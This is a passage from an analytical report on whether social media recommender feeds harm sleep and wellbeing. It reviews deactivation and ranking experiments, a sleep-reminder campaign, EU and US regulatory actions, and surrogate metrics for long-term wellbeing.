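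That would still be several times the effect of leaving Facebook. But the participants knew they were offline and may have expected to feel better. Many also didn't comply. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that 57% installed the app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. The block also removed email, games and news as well as social media, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding recommender systems.

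### Less time on the phone, and more sleep?

Using a smartphone less may improve wellbeing as much as giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their phones for a week, others used them for an hour less each day, and the rest carried on as usual. Depression, anxiety and life satisfaction improved in both groups that changed their habits. Four months later, the improvements were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. However, the participants estimated their own phone use, and such estimates are often inaccurate.

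Across experiments, the average benefit of using social media less is close to what the 2018 Facebook experiment found. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* (Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Ferguson of 27 studies, which found an average effect of 0.088. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). This p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.19, so the true average could be zero or about twice the Facebook estimate.

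Experiments on sleep are much weaker. Maerevoet and colleagues ran one of the more careful trials, with 67 Belgian students who used social media for at least two hours a day. For two weeks, 35 of them were limited to 30 minutes a day and the other 32 carried on as before. An app recorded their phone use and a wrist device tracked their sleep. The limit did not detectably improve sleep, self-esteem, mindfulness or mood.

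With groups of that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.68 standard deviations. If students' average sleep had a standard deviation of an hour, that would be about 41 extra minutes a night. Measuring the same students repeatedly would make somewhat smaller effects detectable. The trial also excluded people with symptoms of depression and people who took sleep medication, who might have benefited most. The 30-minute limit applied to the whole day, so students could still have used all of it in bed.

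*Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation* reports a 2026 trial that did concentrate on bedtime. Half of its 30 students put their phones away two hours before bed. The others built up to two hours gradually, and also received advice about phone-related anxiety and did a breathing exercise each night. The second group's sleep improved more, as measured by wrist-worn trackers. But both groups restricted their phone use, and the breathing exercise alone might explain the difference, so the trial can't show how much sleep people lose because of their phones.

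Observational studies have larger samples, but their results conflict. *Associations Between Both Smartphone Addiction and Objectively Measured Smartphone Use and Sleep* examined students' logged phone use and how long they slept. Compared with students who used their phones for under 21 hours a week, those who used them for at least 63 hours slept less, but those who used them for 21 to 42 hours slept more. *Sleep and smartphone use*, which used data people donated from their iPhones and Apple Watches, found that people slept longer on days when they used their phones more in bed. Perhaps the phone helped them relax, or going to bed early gave them more time to use it and to sleep. People may also use their phones more because they can't sleep.

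Studies that follow people over time can help to establish whether social media use or poor sleep came first. Maerevoet and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.12 between social media use and later sleep health across five studies, equivalent to 1.4% of the variation in sleep health between people. The correlation between sleep and later use was −0.05 and not statistically significant, but it came from only two studies. This evidence slightly favours the view that social media harms sleep, but it does not show whether a typical user loses ten minutes of sleep a night to an evening feed or none.

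The evidence on relationships is also thin, because the Facebook and phone-blocking experiments measured how much time people spent with others, not how well their relationships were going. According to a review that Maerevoet and colleagues cite, some trials found that people felt less lonely when they used social media less, while others found that they felt lonelier.

### Changing the order of the feed

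The best-known ranking experiments compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 election campaign and found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues, whose results appeared in 2026, switched X users between the two kinds of feed. They found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, but none on hostility between supporters of different parties. Both teams set out to study politics, and these results can't show whether anyone slept better or felt happier.

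The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did ask about wellbeing. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the first few dozen posts whenever they opened a feed, and sent them to the researchers' server. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged. The other participants got one of five versions:

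- posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning moved up
- the same, but with insults and outrage also moved down
- posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats replaced other political posts
- posts that challenged political stereotypes replaced other political posts
- extra posts from reliable news organisations appeared in the feed.

Averaged over the five versions, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the extra news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about the other side may simply be unpleasant, and notes that the team had not properly tested the new rankings on users beforehand.

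The effect on wellbeing was −0.003 (standard error 0.019, 95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03). The wellbeing survey asked five questions about the past two weeks, including how often people had woken up feeling fresh and rested. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, which is close to the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020. It would probably have missed a benefit half that size from a new ranking.

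The extension also changed only a small part of what people saw, because it worked on desktop computers and not on phones, where most people use social media. It recorded participants spending about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms, but half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. If the effect of a ranking grew in proportion to the time people spent with it, the same confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.4 for 90 minutes a day, a range that excludes very little. Real effects may not grow like this, but the calculation shows why a null result on desktop computers is weak evidence about phones.

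Even a perfect survey might have found no effect, because the new rankings barely changed how long people spent on the platforms. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, for a combined reduction of about 11 seconds a day, which was not statistically significant. If a feed harms sleep mainly by keeping people up, these rankings could have done little to improve it. Stray and colleagues designed four of them to reduce polarisation and one to improve knowledge of the news. The experiment is better evidence that a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement.

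Facebook's 2018 wellbeing survey was much more precise and also found no difference, but it tested only Facebook's own changes to its ranking. Neither experiment tested a ranking that gave any weight to sleep or the value of outside time.

### Films and sofas

For services that recommend products, researchers have mostly measured how much people consume. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that engagement on Netflix would fall by 4% if the company went back to the kind of recommender it used a decade ago, by 12% if it recommended only popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. The paper also lists earlier studies of companies, including Spotify and the furniture shop Wayfair, in which personalised recommendations increased consumption.

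A shop can't tell from its sales figures whether a customer benefited from buying a recommended sofa. The Netflix researchers think that better retention should partly reflect a benefit to viewers, but they decline to say precisely how much viewers gain. To measure regret, a shop would need to vary its recommendations at random, then ask customers a month or two later whether they were glad of their purchases.

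The Netflix estimates also suggest why ranking might matter less than access to the platform. Even with random recommendations, 84% of engagement would remain, since viewers could still search for a film or continue a series. Ranking probably matters more in a video feed that chooses each clip for the viewer.

### Do small averages settle the matter?

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the 2020 deactivation experiment had found little evidence that social media hurts its users. There is a good case for that reading. The benefits of leaving were small, even though participants knew they had left and may have expected to feel better. Correlations between social media use and poor mental health are also small, and poor mental health may cause some of the heavier use. Some studies reviewed by Maerevoet and colleagues found that depression came before heavier use, although others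 found little sign of this. Allcott and colleagues found that the methods of earlier correlational research would have made Facebook look far more harmful than their 2018 experiment did.

Some people also benefit from social media. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), which criticises recent court verdicts against Meta and YouTube, argues that broad restrictions would hurt the many people whom the platforms help. It draws on the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" is the wrong word for most users but may be right for a small number who can't stop and whose use seriously impairs their lives.

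Nesi's view is compatible with the small averages. If leaving Facebook did nothing for 94% of users and improved the wellbeing of the other 6% by a full standard deviation, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations, which is what the 2020 experiment found. Identifying those 6% is harder. The 2018 experiment found that leaving helped people more if they were unhappier to begin with. But the 2020 experiment, with more than ten times as many Facebook users, found no significant difference by initial mood or by how much people used the platform. If the 6% had all been in the unhappier half, that half would have gained an average of 0.12 standard deviations and the happier half nothing, and an experiment of that size would probably have detected the gap.

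Age and sex may better predict who benefits. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111, while the effects for young men and for older users of either sex were less than half as large and not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance, though the pattern fits the common worry about Instagram and young women. The benefits of leaving Facebook were larger for people over 35. Neither experiment included anyone under 18.

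Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that trials like these are a poor test of the claim that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health since 2012. They test the effect of leaving a platform, but the claim is about joining one. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep doing so for weeks after she quits. The trials are also short. A longer break might bring larger benefits, although Felton accepts that people might get used to the break and return to their previous mood.

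Felton's most important point is that a trial comparing a teenager who quits a platform with a friend who stays can't detect harm that affects them both. The teenager who quits still lives among people who use the platform. They may show her its posts, arrange parties on it without her, or pass on their own low mood. Schools and other institutions have also adapted to it. The students who would have paid for everyone at their university to leave TikTok, but wanted to be paid to leave by themselves, were describing part of this problem.

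This argument weakens the case against large harms but does not show that they exist. Felton takes no position on whether the measured effects should be called small, a label Haidt and Rausch dispute in a 2026 paper. Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups of people who know one another, along with other kinds of evidence.

Some evidence on that scale comes from a 2022 study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which Allcott and colleagues cite. It found that Facebook's arrival at colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a feed's ranking formula can't have been the cause. To measure what ranking does to a whole community, a platform would need to change the feed for everyone at some colleges and not at others, then survey all the students, including those who don't use the platform.

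## Do reminders, time limits and legal duties correct the problem?

A message telling people to go to bed costs a platform almost nothing, so it could be worth sending even if late-night viewing does the average user little harm. But reminders, time limits and most legal duties leave the ranking formula unchanged, so they have to work against a feed that still picks the videos with the highest scores.

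### A campaign to send people to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record sleep reminders. Most of the clips lasted under 30 seconds, and in them the celebrities told viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. Luo and colleagues analysed the platform's experiment within this campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May.

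The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and left the other 90% with the ordinary feed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the reminders' scores for the campaign group, making them more likely to outrank other videos. Once a reminder had appeared in someone's feed, the bonus stopped for that person. Each of these users therefore got at most one boosted reminder, in a feed that offers a typical user about 400 videos a day.

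Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day. In the campaign group, 18.48% saw a reminder, and 2.26% of the other group did too because the clips could also reach people without the bonus. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and the campaign had no detectable effect on how much those people used it.

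Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% across the whole campaign group, including the large majority who never saw a reminder. To estimate the effect on people who saw one only because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues in effect divided the difference between the groups by 0.1622, the amount by which the campaign raised the share of people who saw a reminder. This assumes that the campaign affected people only by showing them a reminder.

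| Change during the campaign | Everyone in the campaign group | People who saw a reminder because of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time spent playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time spent on live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The platform's typical user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app. If the people in the experiment did the same, total use rose by about two and a half minutes a day across the whole campaign group, and by about 15 minutes a day among those who saw a reminder because of the bonus.

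The increase also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The paper's margins of error are too narrow because they treat each person's eight days as unrelated observations. But even if each person had behaved identically every day, the rise in late-night use during the campaign would be more than 12 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

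Luo and colleagues had no data on sleep or wellbeing. Some of the extra viewers may have been shift workers relaxing after work, or people who would have lain awake anyway. But the campaign increased late-night use, when its stated aim was to reduce it.

### Why did viewing rise?

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about people's tastes. Before it began, the feed rarely offered celebrity clips to some people who would have enjoyed them, so the platform had few records of how those people reacted. The bonus led the feed to show them these clips, and the platform logged their responses. Later updates to the model used those logs to choose other videos. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

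The changes in people's feeds give this account some support. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the campaign group's feeds had a 3.9% larger share of games, a 2.5% larger share of anime and a 2.4% smaller share of books than the other group's. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. Live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, did not gain share.

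The effect did not fade soon after the reminders stopped, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain it. Advertising is a more serious rival explanation, since seeing a favourite actor might make people want more celebrity clips. But viewers played a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the app in general, although that ought to have increased live-stream viewing too.

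Their explanation still has gaps. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, far less than games. During the campaign, the shifts between categories added up to about 0.4% of the feed, or fewer than two videos in 400. That looks too small to account for a 14.75% rise in late-night use, so better choices of videos within categories would have to explain most of it. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because the recommender takes the time of day into account. People who watch more at night might get a different mix of videos even if the model had learned nothing new about them. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people whose feeds already contained a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

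The experiment had no third group that saw the same celebrities talking about something else, so it can't show whether the request to sleep persuaded anybody, only that any such effect was smaller than whatever kept people watching. It also doesn't show that reminders always backfire. A plain message that covers the screen reveals nothing about whether someone likes a particular actor, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether changes to the interface would have the same effect.

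The reminder was also a video in the feed, so viewers could swipe past it. In the earlier example of a viewer at 1 a.m., the best choice was to show no video. A reminder can encourage the viewer to stop watching, but the ranking formula still selects another video for anyone who keeps swiping.

### Time limits that few people switch on

TikTok offers screen-time limits, "sleep hours" that prompt people to close the app for the night, and badges for those who stick to their limits, according to Euronews (2026). The company says experts have no one-size-fits-all approach to screen time, so it gives people tools to decide for themselves. This position is reasonable up to a point, since many participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were content with how long they spent on their phones.

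But hardly anyone uses the tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's risk reports to the EU with internal documents made public through American lawsuits. Those documents show that often fewer than 2% of minors used features such as time management tools, break reminders and parental controls. According to the report, 1.5% of TikTok users switched on screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025.

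If 1.5% of users switched breaks on, even an excellent tool would have little effect across the platform. Suppose the breaks reduced those users' time by 22 minutes a day, as the optional limits did in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. Average use across the platform would fall by about 20 seconds a day.

Most of the volunteers who could set limits in that experiment did so, so low adoption doesn't prove that people have no interest in them. But those limits were hard to override on the spot, whereas someone already watching at 1 a.m. can dismiss a prompt and may barely notice doing so. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, internal documents suggest that some of the companies' tools may be less effective because of how they are designed.

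The documents also show that both companies collect detailed data on how long young people use their apps, how much of that use is late at night, and which patterns of use look compulsive. Their published European risk reports include very little of this data. Missing records are therefore not the main obstacle for late-night use.

The companies' reports also lack the data outsiders need to judge whether the tools work. TikTok could test whether its bedtime prompts reduce late-night use by switching them on for a random half of users and comparing the two halves. Platforms run such tests on ranking changes all the time, and the Chinese campaign is a good reason to run one on a safety feature too.

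### What European law asks platforms to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to manage risks, moderate content and be transparent. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A separate article covers the protection of minors, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that guidelines on protecting children also deal with addictive behaviour.

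These duties require companies to consider parts of a user's life that their ranking formulas omit. They don't require a company to maximise wellbeing or specify how much weight to give sleep against viewing time, so a platform can keep its objective if the safeguards around it work. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker mentions a report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion, a strong reason to avoid a breach.

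TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can assess a risk without measuring it well. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) describes how TikTok accepts in the report that watching many similar videos may harm someone's wellbeing even if each video follows the rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use. But TikTok rated these risks together in a broad category that also included social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

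Part of the evidence for the lower rating was the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But that number is a poor proxy for how well TikTok's main safeguard against repeated content works. This safeguard, which TikTok calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that break no rules. Isola would measure how often, and for how long, people still receive a run of videos that is harmful because of the repetition.

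### Findings that are not yet final

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings about feed design in 2026. A fourth, in July, concerned how TikTok protects minors' accounts.

| Date | Company | What the Commission objected to | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender |
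| 10 July | Meta | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos that can harm mental health | Give more weight to what users say they want, stop relying on viewing time, make controls easier to reach |

In July, the Commission said that Meta, like TikTok, had disregarded available information about minors' use of Instagram and Facebook at night (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). A spokesperson said at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much of that time is due to the design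 of the feed.

The Commission also found that people could easily dismiss both companies' time limits, including those that Meta switches on by default for teenagers, and that their parental controls require time and technical skill from parents. Turning off autoplay might help more because, in the two-selves model, it would give the reflective self a chance to stop between videos, though the feed would still rank those videos the same way.

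The November case is about the recommender itself. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Hundreds of these in a row may hurt someone who is anxious about food, even though a single one may be harmless. This is another failure of separability, because the effect of a video depends on the others around it, so a formula that scores each video separately will miss the harm.

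Officials said they had examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives people direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Of the three cases, this one comes closest to requiring a new objective, since watch time is one of the main things such feeds are optimised for.

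Withholding a safeguard from a control group is one of the best ways to learn whether it works, but it can raise an ethical problem because it leaves some people without protection that the company already has reason to think they need. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can tell from a single case whether the changes would have made a difference.

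By early December 2026, the Commission had not issued a final decision on any of these findings. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out that the Commission's decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on the November case in April 2028, and appeals could add years.

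*Press-Release Governance* also doubts that the Commission would win in court. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay and infinite scroll, so Meta could argue that it couldn't have known it had to switch them off. The article accepts that compulsive use is a real harm, but argues that the Commission should first have issued guidelines on what counts as a systemic risk and an effective remedy. It regards the findings as the start of a negotiation, since a company may prefer to redesign its app rather than spend years in litigation.

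In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) also wants clearer rules, but mainly because she considers the design of these platforms inherently toxic and wants regulators to stop "tinkering around the edges". Two planned laws may include some clearer rules. Isola says the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to offer effective controls for disabling autoplay and infinite scroll. According to Martin, the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

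Much would depend on how regulators interpreted "solely". A formula that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to a survey answer would not rely solely on engagement. In the earlier four-attribute example, an objective that included everything users valued still left them worse off when its weights were lopsided enough.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American courts have approached the same features through individual claims of harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) presents the verdict as part of a shift in social media litigation from the content of posts to the design of platforms. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports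 that a judge refused in June to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube did the same days later, so the verdict could still be overturned.

A court can examine one person's sleep, schooling and family life in far more detail than a platform's logs do. But a court case has no control group, and a verdict about one user can't resolve the scientific dispute over average harm. Nor does it establish which objective a company should use instead. The case affects other users mainly by making similar claims more expensive to fight, which gives companies a reason to settle.

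TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before a trial was due to start. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company will impose a two-hour daily limit on teenagers in the state and bar them from the app between midnight and 6 a.m. It will also prompt them to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use, and let them choose an unpersonalised feed. Alabama could receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar settlements. Meta agreed to roughly similar changes in the summer, when it settled claims by nearly every state.

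A compulsory limit applies to teenagers whether or not they would switch on a tool themselves, which only 1.5% of people do. It also caps the time they can spend on a feed, although a frightening video at 11:50 p.m. may still keep a teenager awake after the app has shut. The limits don't help adults, such as the viewer who has to be up at half past six. Some teenagers will also get around them by giving a false age, even though the settlement requires stronger age checks.

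Teenagers may also switch to another app at midnight. Meta had called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt standards like its own. It has a commercial reason to want this, because a company that is alone in limiting use can lose users' time to its rivals. Common rules would remove that disadvantage and make the limits more likely to protect sleep.

Huamani's report describes what TikTok has to change, but nobody yet knows how the changes will affect sleep. If the new rules apply only in Alabama for a while, researchers could compare how long teenagers sleep there and in neighbouring states, before and after the change. Because they would be measuring sleep rather than time on TikTok, the result would account for any time teenagers moved to YouTube.

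## Can a better proxy metric stand in for long-term wellbeing?

Platforms have changed their main proxy metric several times, usually because the old one rewarded things that users didn't value. YouTube adopted viewing time as a reform in 2012, and the European Commission now wants TikTok to stop relying on it. Each new metric fixed faults in the previous one, but none measured outcomes such as whether users got enough sleep.

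### From clicks to minutes

YouTube used to choose recommendations by the number of clicks a video received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares this to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly landed on its channel while flicking through. YouTube's later account of its recommender gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on several promising thumbnails and finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The old system counted each of those clicks in the video's favour.

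Counting watch time fixed this, because the fan leaves the bedroom videos after a few seconds and watches the real highlights for 20 minutes. Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube made the change, but time spent watching rose, and Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that retention rose in the long run.

When YouTube announced the new policy, it treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It favoured videos that lengthened the whole session, including whatever the viewer watched next, so a video that kept someone up until two in the morning did well. Goodrow, the engineer who wrote the later account, admits he has stayed up late watching random videos. He mentions language lessons and cooking tutorials on YouTube as better uses of that time, but not sleep.

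### Facebook counts conversations

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced in January 2018 that Facebook would prioritise posts likely to start conversations, and friends and family over publishers. Mark Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. According to KEYT, when the company was choosing the new metric, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that who was involved mattered more than whether the interaction was a comment or a share.

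*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the resulting points system, drawing on internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a quarrel with ten significant comments scored as much as 300 likes.

The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that under the new ranking, a list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had an interest in complaining, but political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

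The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell, as the company had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. The evidence on users' opinions is less clear. Many said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse, but a comparison with a holdout group found a 0.5% increase in the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating. The comparison is better evidence about the ranking itself, since people can come to dislike a feed for other reasons. General wellbeing, as described earlier, did not detectably change.

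The new metric reduced passive viewing, but it used comments as a proxy for relationships. Friends making plans and strangers insulting each other both produce comments, while the time the friends then spend together in person produces none.

### Asking about individual items

Platforms can ask people whether a video was worth watching. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube had also adopted a metric called "quality watch time" before deciding how it would work, even though the company used such metrics in decisions about staff pay and the recommender.

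Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was typically around 0.2, though sometimes higher. At 0.2, the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the 1% of items with the highest predicted ratings would receive actual ratings only about 0.53 standard deviations above average. The top 1% chosen by a perfect model would be 2.67 standard deviations above average. No real model could achieve that, because people don't answer consistently even about the same video.

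A weak prediction can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube points out that people can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It relies on human evaluators, and models trained on their judgements, to demote such videos.

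Surveys about individual items correct for clickbait and for some of the things people watch without enjoying, but they miss effects their questions don't cover. Someone who watches a cooking lesson at 1 a.m. could truthfully give it five stars and still be exhausted at work the next day.

### When "long-term value" means coming back

Many companies now treat retention as the outcome that matters and use other metrics to predict it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 platforms. It describes the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users six months later. The paper states that the long-term outcomes platforms care about are business outcomes.

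*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest optimises for "long-term user value". To find early signs of it, the researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. The researchers counted it as success if a person was active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were, and the researchers looked for behaviour that preceded this change.

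Their method is an advance on counting clicks. Clicks seemed to predict success, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for how many images each person had seen. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth remained good signs. People also tended to return sooner after longer sessions, with the median return about 2.2 hours earlier after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are observational. Even if they were causal, return time wouldn't distinguish someone planning a kitchen from someone who can't leave the app alone, because both would come back sooner.

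*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a paper by Netflix researchers, uses engagement and variety as proxies for value to the firm, rather than users' wellbeing, because both correlate strongly with satisfaction and retention.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines "long-term user value" quite differently, as outcomes that match people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. By that definition, a recommender could deliver long-term value to someone who wants to use it less.

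### How a surrogate is supposed to work

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict how a change will affect a later outcome. Medical researchers use surrogates to avoid waiting years for a result, as when a trial measures blood pressure instead of counting strokes. This is safe if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. For a feed, this means that once we know someone's early behaviour and background, also knowing which version of the feed they had wouldn't help us predict their later wellbeing.

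One measurement seldom meets this condition, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. It works in four steps:

1. Take past users whose early behaviour *S*, background *X* and later outcome *Y* are all on record, and fit a model μ(*S*, *X*) that gives the average outcome for people with each combination of *S* and *X*.
2. Run a short experiment that assigns people at random to the old or new feed, and record their early behaviour.
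3. Use the model to predict a later outcome for each person in the experiment.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the old feed from the average prediction for the new one.

Suppose past users' active days over six months averaged 10 plus 15 for each day they were active in the first week. If a new feed raises average first-week activity from 4.0 days to 4.1, the company can predict after one week that the six-month average would rise from 70 active days to 71.5.

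*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind using early measurements to estimate long-term outcomes. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both which feed people get and their later outcomes, a condition that random assignment meets. Second, the change in feed must affect later outcomes only through what the early measurements capture. Third, the relationship between early measurements and later outcomes must be the same for people in the experiment as for past users.

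The method can work well for business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) summarises a study of 200 Netflix experiments in which predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with outcomes at 63 days 95% of the time. Precision was lower, at 79%, so the later data did not support about one in five of the launches that the early data favoured.

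An index for wellbeing can replace a long wait for results, but to build one, a company would first need to measure how past users' lives had gone, because the model in step 1 has to learn from *Y*. Sigerson and colleagues also found that the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the outcome itself, is often hard to beat. For wellbeing, that would be a survey during the launch test, which would need an enormous sample to detect a small effect.

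An index seems to avoid that problem. If early behaviour explains 4% of the variation in wellbeing, predicted wellbeing varies only a fifth as much as actual wellbeing, so its standard error is a fifth as large. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would then take about 6,300 people in each group instead of 157,000. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that these narrow margins of error are right only if the assumptions hold. If they don't, the company gets a precise estimate of something other than the effect on long-term wellbeing.

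### A gain of one that is a loss of a half

Let a user's wellbeing be 0.5*S* − *D*, where *S* is visits to the app and *D* is lost sleep. In the company's historical data, visits and lost sleep happen to be unrelated, so its model correctly estimates that each extra visit goes with half a point more wellbeing. The company then uses visits to judge three changes.

| Change | Effect on visits | Effect on lost sleep | Predicted effect on wellbeing | Actual effect |
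|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Late-night autoplay | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Feed that stops at bedtime | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

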